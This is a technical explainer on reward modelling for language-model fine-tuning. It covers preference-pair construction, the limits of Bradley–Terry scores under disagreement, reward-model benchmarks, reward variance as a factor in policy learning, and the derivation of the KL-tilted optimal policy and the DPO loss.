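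They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, so the whole ranking contributes to one update. This saves computation because the network scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair that includes it. Without averaging, a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs). Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably with this change.

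Labellers can also report how strongly they prefer a response. Meta used this information in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

In Lambert's example, the chosen response has a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, so m = 3. At a score gap of 1, the margin raises the loss from 0.313 to 2.127 and the gradient weight from 0.269 to 0.881. The loss returns to 0.313 only when the gap reaches 4. The margin pushes the scores of clearly better and clearly worse responses further apart, but σ of the score gap no longer gives the predicted probability of a choice. Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk at larger scale.

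### Three rejected answers to one question

Suppose a traveller asks, "My train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?" The chosen response is "You arrive at 16:15, because 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes." It could be paired with any of these rejected responses.

| Rejected response | Difference from the chosen one | What the label can teach |
|---|---|---|
| "That depends on the railway, so check the timetable." | No arrival time, no calculation, another tone | Any mixture of these differences |
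| "You arrive at 16:05, because 95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes." | One wrong conversion | That the arithmetic matters |
| "You arrive at 16:15: 20 minutes to 15:00, then another 75." | Another explanation of the same answer | One labeller's taste, or chance |

The evasive answer is an easy negative. Suppose the network represents five equal-sized differences between it and the chosen response, only one of which is that the chosen response gives the correct time. If the weights on these five features start at zero, they rise together. When the score gap reaches 4, each weight is 0.8 and the gradient weight is down to 0.018, so further training on this pair changes the weights very little. The answer "16:05" shares the other four features with the correct answer, so the correct answer scores only 0.8 higher, and the model predicts that people will choose it 69% of the time. A pair with "16:05"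 as the rejected response would raise only the weight on correctness.

Comparing the two correct answers gives a noisy label. Even if only 55% of people prefer the chosen explanation, a single label marks it as the better one. This noise would average out over many labels, but with only a few, the model could learn an accidental preference for, say, the word "because".

According to Liu, Shi and Sun, the information a comparison gives about the weights is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) multiplied by a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' features. The scalar factor is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.018 when they differ by 4. The most useful comparisons are therefore between responses whose features differ a lot but whose scores are close. The direction of the feature difference also matters. The comparison with the evasive answer gives information only about the sum of the five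 weights, however many people label it, so separating the weight on correctness from the others takes a pair like the one with "16:05".

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) isolated the effect of hard negatives in a related task, training a network to match texts by the opinion they express. A hard negative kept the original wording but reversed the stance, while a hard positive expressed the same stance in different words. On hard test cases, accuracy was 78.9% after training with only hard negatives, 74.1% with only hard positives, and 79.9% with both. On natural text, adding hard positives to hard negatives improved results by 1.7 points.

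Developers can produce hard negatives automatically when correctness is checkable. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples four wrong answers per problem from the model. If the model keeps getting an easy problem right, the method creates wrong answers by swapping an operator or flipping a sign. Lambert describes a similar method for instructions. A developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asks again without that condition, and uses the second poem as the rejected response to the full request. In Lambert's example, the second poem was also worse as a poem, so the pair does not isolate whether the response followed the instruction.

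Pairs also go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose reinforcement learning has removed the evasive answers and the conversion errors, but the policy has started ending its replies with "I have double-checked this." If no labelled pair contains such a claim, the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores one. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that developers now prefer pairs from the current family of models, but there is little public evidence for this, and much of it is indirect. For example, the Llama 2 project collected comparisons and retrained in several rounds.

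### Pairs without new human labels

Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) added a training stage between language-model pretraining and the final training on preferences. This stage used millions of pairs built from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. With only 500 pairs of final training data, it clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but not for smaller ones.

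These pairs worked better in a binary format than in a ranked one. In the ranked version, the model learned to score the better text above the worse one. In the binary version, each comparison contained two copies of the same text, one tagged "good" and the other "bad". The model learned to score the "good" copy higher if the text was the better of the original pair, and the "bad" copy higher if it was the worse. The binary version led by an average of 5% after final training on 500 pairs and 2% after 5,000, probably because ranked pretraining fixes an ordering, such as what Reddit users like, that later training has to undo.

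They also tried replacing the worse Reddit comments with text from a language model. This helped most on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion whose wrong answers are all machine-written, and had mixed effects on ethics questions that contained no machine-written text. The reward model had probably learned, in part, to recognise machine-written text.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) made pairs from the policy's own responses. They trained a base preference model on half of a human dataset, sampled 64 responses to each remaining prompt, and used the base model to pick the best and the worst. They added the pairs that passed filters for confidence and for how likely the policy was to write each response to the training data for a new reward model. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose by up to about 2.3%, whereas doubling the human data typically adds about 1%.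 Policies trained with the new reward models also improved. One probable reason is that the human comparisons did not always involve responses typical of the policy.

Their theoretical argument for choosing extremes is that the labels are likely to be right. If the base model's predicted probabilities are always within ε of the truth, the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of samples grows, which is 80% for ε = 0.1. The guarantee cannot hold for a prompt whose responses are all about equally good, because no pair then has a clear winner. Extreme pairs also tend to be easy to tell apart. If the base model overrates long answers, the new labels will be biased towards length too, which fits the finding that better base models gained more.

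Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed quality from the pretraining labels entirely. Their method, POLAR, collects responses from many language models. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and learns to score the candidate higher when the same model wrote both responses. For two responses a₁ and a₂ from one model and b from another, the loss is

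−log σ( r(a₁, a₂) − r(a₁, b) ).

This is the InfoNCE setup with a single negative. The label comes from the record of which model wrote each response. The ideal score is roughly the log of the ratio between the candidate's probability under the model that wrote the reference and its probability under the other models. Training uses human judgments only in the second stage, when people rank three responses to a prompt. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

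In reinforcement learning with PPO, the seven-billion-parameter version of POLAR raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. A conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters raised it to 49.6%. But POLAR also had a reference answer for every prompt, which the conventional model lacked. Ablations on another policy, InternLM3 8B, help separate the effect of the reference answers from other influences.

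| Training signal for InternLM3 8B | Average on 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5% |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 56.4% |
| Conventional reward model, same human rankings | 59.7% |
| Reward model with references, no contrastive pretraining | 60.8% |
| Full POLAR | 63.2% |

Contrastive pretraining therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained, and the references account for about one more. Reward models without the pretraining looked competitive when Dou and colleagues tested them only on predicting preferences, but proved weaker when used to train a policy.

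### Curated and weighted collections

By 2025, tens of millions of preference pairs were publicly available, many of them labelled by language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. They started with pairs that people had checked carefully. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it judged wrongly or with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved eight new pairs for each misjudged pair, four for each pair judged correctly with 60% confidence, and one for each pair judged correctly with 90% confidence. Language models then relabelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. In a final automatic stage, the researchers applied the resulting reward models to the rest of the collection.

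In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the one trained on the small initial set, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. The final eight-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so many of the discarded pairs were usable comparisons in which the wrong response had been labeled as better.

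Experiments on a single round measured how much careful checking contributed. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. In a separate test of human labelling, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when labellers also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they had search engines, code execution and other tools as well. Careful labels are especially valuable for hard pairs, because a labeller who skims may miss the error that separates the two responses.

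In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) replaced the decision to keep or discard each pair with a learned weight. Every pair starts with a weight of 1. The method trains a reward model, measures its loss on a small trusted target set, and computes how that loss would change if each pair had counted slightly more during training. It then raises the weights of pairs that would lower the loss, reduces the others, and repeats.

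One study trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on about 156,000 comparisons from users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, aiming for accuracy on science, mathematics and coding. When all comparisons counted equally, the test loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Learned weights on the comparisons reduced it to 0.557. When all methods used the same stopping rule, the loss was 0.578 with weighting and 0.619 with the best method that discarded pairs. Discarding most of the data also tended to leave pairs that favoured longer responses, which may have taught the reward model to use length as a shortcut.

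Weighting also affected whether synthetic labels helped. With equal weights, adding 110,000 pairs labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human-labelled ones gave no improvement over the human pairs alone, but with learned weights the mixture beat either source alone. Weights learned on the small model also improved reward models of up to seven billion parameters, so developers need not repeat the compute-intensive search at full size.

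The target set determines which pairs count as useful, so its errors and biases carry over into the weights. The set can be small, however. Driss and colleagues tested how best to use a fixed number of trusted science pairs. For every number they tried, it was best to reserve 250 pairs for setting the weights and train on the rest.

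## How well one score represents human preferences

Better pairs and cleaner labels help a reward model estimate its scores more precisely, but they don't settle whether one number per response can represent what people prefer. The case that it can rests on three assumptions:

- Each response to a prompt has one fixed value.
- A person's choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their values, plus random noise that follows a logistic curve.
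- The people who supply the labels share the same values.

If all three hold, training works even with very few comparisons per response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to learn from features that responses share. The paper proves that a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss still recovers the true differences in value as the number of comparisons grows, if value varies smoothly with those features.

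### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose Ann ranks three replies A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To predict a split of 2 to 1, a Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of log 2, or 0.693. It would therefore need

r_A − r_B = r_B − r_C = r_C − r_A = 0.693,

which is impossible, because these three gaps always sum to zero. With the same number of labels on each pair, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who simply named the majority's choice would be right 67% of the time. No set of scores can match that, since any ranking of the three replies gets at least one pair backwards and is right at most 56% of the time.

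Equal scores still summarize this vote fairly, because no reply is preferred overall. Missing comparisons cause a larger error. If nobody compares C with A, the model can fit the other two pairs exactly by scoring A 1.386 above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only 33% do. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so a preference dataset will rarely contain the labels needed to reveal the cycle.

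A cycle of this kind requires at least one contested comparison. If each person's ranking is consistent, the three majorities in the cycle cannot add up to more than 200%, so at least one pair must split 2 to 1 or more evenly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that one person's choices can also form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, a reader might pick the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is clearly more accurate. If B is shorter and slightly less accurate than A, and C is shorter and slightly less accurate than B, this reader may prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C, where the accuracy gap is larger.

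One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses pairwise preferences directly instead of a score. The goal is a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. For Ann, Ben and Chloe, that policy gives each reply a third of the time. Against a policy that always answers A, its win rate is 50% when it also answers A, 33% when it answers B and 67% when it answers C, for an average of 50%. The method needs a model that judges two responses together, so it lacks the convenience of scoring each response once.

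### The shape of the noise

Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses Gaussian noise instead of a logistic curve, but its predictions are similar. If 73.1% of people prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C, the logistic model predicts that 88.1% prefer A to C, and the Gaussian model predicts 89.1%. Distinguishing the two models would take several thousand labels comparing A with C. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the logistic version became popular because it fitted game results somewhat better and was mathematically convenient.

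A reward model's score mixes how much better a response is with how easily people can tell. This is a bigger problem when some differences are harder to see than others. Suppose one proof is much better than another, but most labellers cannot follow either, and only 55% choose the better one. The fitted gap between the two scores is then 0.2. A small difference in tone between two emails may be obvious to everyone, and if 62% choose the warmer one, the fitted gap is 0.5.

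The ranking can still be correct when the noise has a different shape. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the learned scores rank responses by their average value if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response. This distribution can be uniform or bell-shaped, for example. The proof example doesn't meet this condition because its noise is much larger than the noise for the emails.

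### People who disagree

If 60% of labellers prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The gap is the same whether the 40% barely care or would suffer real harm from the majority's choice. It is also the same if every labeller is equally unsure and picks reply A 60% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and a mention of the grant is worth −1 unit to each of them and 20 units to each of the others. The average value of mentioning it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But four in five labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the response without it 1.386 higher.

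No training method can fix this using comparisons alone. If the grant information were worth only 0.2 units to low-income students, the labels would be the same, but the average value of mentioning it would be −0.76. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from comparisons will, for some populations, rank responses differently than their average value would.

They also worked out what the pooled score does measure. With unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs, and a score that can take any value for each response, training ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Here it is the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. The gradient shows why. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of response a is proportional to

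Σ [ σ(r_a − r_b) − p(a, b) ],

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and the sum runs over all the other responses b. At the minimum the sum is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for a equals its actual average win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so the order of the scores matches the order of the actual averages.

This can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

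| Pair | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. B therefore gets the highest score, about 0.31 above A, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Without C in the data, A would score 0.405 above B. The order of two replies can depend on which other replies labellers compared them with.

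Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. But Borda counts limit the influence of small groups with extreme preferences, because they depend on how each person ranks the responses and not on how strongly the person feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this ignores what the low-income students have at stake, but that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

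Separating the groups would help, but pairwise labels may not be enough to do so. Suppose half the labellers rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because B would never come first. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof by other researchers that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of labeller in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more replies are necessary.

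Labels collected under different instructions cause the same problem. In a public dataset from Anthropic, half the labels mark the more helpful response and half mark the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the full dataset. They tested the models on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

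| Labels used in training | How often the harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with an ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a distribution of values that the network predicts for each response. Responses that are helpful but harmful score low because the two kinds of label conflict, which makes their distributions wide. The cautious score nearly halves the ordinary score's failure rate, whereas the mean of the same distribution raises it to 32.1%. The cautious score is two points less accurate than the ordinary one, but it can be used without knowing which instruction produced each label.

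### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* offers a general defence against these objections. A system that picks the best of several responses needs only their order. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3, scores of 1, 4 and 9 lead to the same pick, even though they imply different win probabilities. The paper calls this requirement order consistency and argues that developers can drop the Bradley–Terry loss and instead train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win its comparison, using the classifier's raw output as the score.

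The paper also proves that, under strict conditions, a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels will usually order responses correctly. When the guarantee's error parameter ε is 0.05, annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on almost all pairs, and the reward model must agree with more than 95% of the labels. Even then, the guaranteed accuracy is below 80%. Real models may do better because this is a worst-case bound, but people's labels fall far short of these conditions.

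The defence also assumes that a true order exists. It works well when the noise curve is wrong, because changing the curve stretches the scores but keeps their order. It doesn't help in the example of Ann, Ben and Chloe, whose pooled choices have no order to preserve, or in the Pell Grant example, where the labels rank the response with the lower average value above the other.

Ranking responses correctly is also not enough when a method averages rewards, as reinforcement learning does. For example, if three responses score 0, 1 and 1.1, a policy that always gives the middle response averages 1, while a policy that gives the best and worst responses equally often averages 0.55. If the top score were 10 instead, the order would be the same, but the second policy would average 5 and training would favour it.

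### How accurate a reward model can be

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Disagreement among people limits accuracy. If a share q ≥ 0.5 of people prefer one response, even a perfect model matches a random person's label only with probability q. Two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)².

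InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, q would be 0.84 and the best possible accuracy would be 84%. If instead labellers were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 73%. Any other pattern of disagreement gives a limit between these two figures. The 72.6% that Siththaranjan and colleagues measured on helpfulness labels comes from a different dataset, but these limits show that an accuracy in the low seventies may leave little room for improvement.

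The limit also depends on how different the responses are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* describes a case where quality follows a bell curve and labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. In one setting, 67.5% of labels match the true order, and this rises to 84.3% when the variance in quality is ten times as large. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how difficult the pairs were.

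Many benchmarks avoid the limit by using responses that are demonstrably right or wrong. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are real users' questions that had not appeared in earlier tests. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25% on them, compared with 50% on pairs. The format is also harder for good models. If a reward model scores the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it scores the right answer above all three only 73% of the time.

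Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop may be because developers tuned their models to the old test. Scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for outside reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained.

The best model averaged 84.1%, but its scores varied widely by subject. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 66.3% on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". A program can easily check such instructions, so developers can sometimes avoid this weakness by using a verifier.

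One part of RewardBench 2 tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.2, "blue" 0.9 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5. The order is acceptable, but the gap between "red" and "blue" implies that 75% of people prefer "red", and that gap is larger than the one between "blue" and "brown". A policy trained on these scores would learn to output "red" every time. The benchmark gives full credit only if the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

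### Length, style and rewording

People often prefer longer answers, partly because they contain more information, so a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores may be predicting the labels correctly. The model is biased if it gives longer answers more points than their content justifies. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 points for every 100 words. It would score a wrong answer 0.25 points higher than a correct one that is 250 words shorter. This model could still look accurate on ordinary test pairs, where the longer answer is often the better one.

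RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, exposes such shortcuts using correct and incorrect answers written in several styles. Its hard examples pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. Another benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or format of its inputs in ways that should not affect which response is better, then checks whether the reward model still prefers the same one. Malik and colleagues cite its results as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle, and see this as a reason to examine the distribution of scores as well as accuracy.

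Language models prompted as judges are also susceptible to stylistic shortcuts, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes to the lack of a structured procedure for evaluating responses. They can also favour whichever response comes first. *RM-OPD* (2026) randomises the order of the responses in its tests, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trains its judge on every pair in both orders. A conventional reward model is unaffected by order because it scores each response separately.

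### Judges and conventional reward models in 2026

The comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026) partly supports Lambert's view that judges tend to perform worse than conventional reward models. It includes generative reward models, which are language models trained to write an evaluation before giving a verdict, and general models prompted to act as judges.

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
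|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Conventional | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Conventional | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RationaleRM, 30 billion | Generative | – | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| RRM, 32 billion | Generative | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

The prompted judges are far behind the best conventional model, but both date from 2024. By mid-2025, newer judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro had narrowed the gap on RewardBench 2. In Malik and colleagues' results, a 72-billion-parameter judge called LMUnit came within two points of Skywork. Papers still often use the old judges as baselines, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* did in November 2026. Lambert's generalisation therefore holds for judges from 2024, but these tables are poor evidence about the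 language models that developers would use as judges today. Among models trained specifically to evaluate, neither type consistently leads. RationaleRM beats Skywork on JudgeBench but loses to it on RM-Bench.

Differences in test procedure make small gaps between scores hard to interpret. *RM-OPD* splits each four-response question in RewardBench 2 into three pairs, which raises the score for random guessing from 25% to 50%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows its judges all four responses together but leaves out questions with several correct answers. On RM-Bench, a judge can read both responses side by side, while a conventional reward model must score each one separately. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* warns that its judge's RM-Bench results are not directly comparable with those of conventional models.

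### Accurate reward models can be slow teachers

A benchmark is useful to developers if it predicts which reward model will produce the best policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy gradient depends on the distances between them. Take a simple policy with one adjustable parameter θ for each response, where raising θ_y makes response y more probable. The gradient of the average reward is

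∂(average reward) / ∂θ_y = π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the probability of response y and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If two responses are equally likely and score 1 and 0, the gradient for the better one is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both reward models order the responses correctly, but the second moves the policy a fiftieth as far in the first step.

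Reward variance is the variance of the scores across responses sampled from the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3, with other factors held fixed. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The result applies to both the proxy reward and the true reward. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and it cannot grow quickly once training begins because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

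Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant changes their variance, so comparing variances makes sense only if the reward models use the same overall scale. On a common scale, low variance means that most of a reward model's range covers differences that don't occur among the policy's responses. For example, if it scores sensible answers 10 points above gibberish but good answers only 0.1 above mediocre ones, a policy that never writes gibberish would learn little from it.

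Some policy-gradient methods rescale the rewards within each prompt. GRPO samples a group of responses, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This division would correct scores that are merely compressed, but it also magnifies meaningless differences. For this reason, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* left it out when training its judge.

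To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and relabelled a public preference dataset with it. They trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. They also built one that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the gaps between scores. They then used each one to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table shows three of the five trained reward models, the compressed one and the true reward.

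| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only a handful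 of reward models, and the negative one is largely due to the model that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward. They point out that accuracy does not generally hurt. More accurate models typically moved the policy less from its starting point to reach the same true reward, and with longer training the imperfect models' advantage can disappear as the policy exploits their errors.

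The table also shows why the source of the test pairs matters. Of the five reward models, the one trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate on the dataset's responses and the least accurate on the policy's. Standard benchmarks use responses from other models, so they could have ranked it first.

High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward. The reward model that worked best differed between policies and was not always the most accurate.

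Low reward variance doesn't hinder best-of-N selection, because the method compares scores and never computes a gradient from them. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the gaps between its scores. This helps explain why RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-16 selection much better than those of reinforcement learning.

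## The policy that a reward implies, and training it directly on comparisons

When reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best policy for any reward function. Solving that formula for the reward lets the policy itself serve as a reward model, so developers can train it on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### The reward-tilted policy

Written out for a prompt x, the KL-penalised objective is

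J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reward-tilted policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes in an appendix, is short. Write r as β · log exp(r/β) and merge it with the penalty:

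J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z(x) · π*(y|x), so

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so only π* maximizes the objective. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a weak one with reward 0, a fair one with reward 1 and a good one with reward 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing each product by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

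| Policy | Weak | Fair | Good | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

Always giving the good response would give an average reward of 2 and a divergence of 1.61 nats from the reference policy. Subtracting the divergence at β = 1 leaves 0.39, compared with 1.03 for the optimal policy and 0.70 for the reference policy.

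Adding 7 to all three rewards would multiply every product, and therefore Z, by the same factor, so the policy would not change. The per-prompt offset that comparisons leave undetermined therefore does not affect the policy. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

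### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior. Maximising J then amounts to variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior.

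In the three-response example, the reference odds of the good response against the weak one are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. At β = 1, the reward gap of 2 multiplies these odds by 7.39, giving 2.96. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 7.39 is also the odds that a labeller prefers the good response to the weak one. So at β = 1, the update is as strong as the evidence from one comparison. At β = 0.5 it is as strong as the evidence from two independent comparisons that agree, and at β = 0.1, from ten. Developers choose this strength by setting β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine it.

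Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect and the search exhaustive. They also separate the choice of which distribution to aim for from the choice of how to approximate it, which reinforcement learning tends to mix together. Policy gradients are one way to approximate the target. Another is to sample from the reference policy and discard some of the results.

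They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while some methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. The identity J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*) only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising a divergence, so both descriptions are correct. The Bayesian reading is more useful for comparing training methods, because it gives them a common target.

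### From the optimum to a loss on comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the tilted policy and solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

In the example at β = 1, the log ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and log Z is 1.027. Adding log Z to each log ratio recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

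Computing Z(x) for a real language model would mean summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term therefore cancels. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β · log [π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β · log [π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] ).

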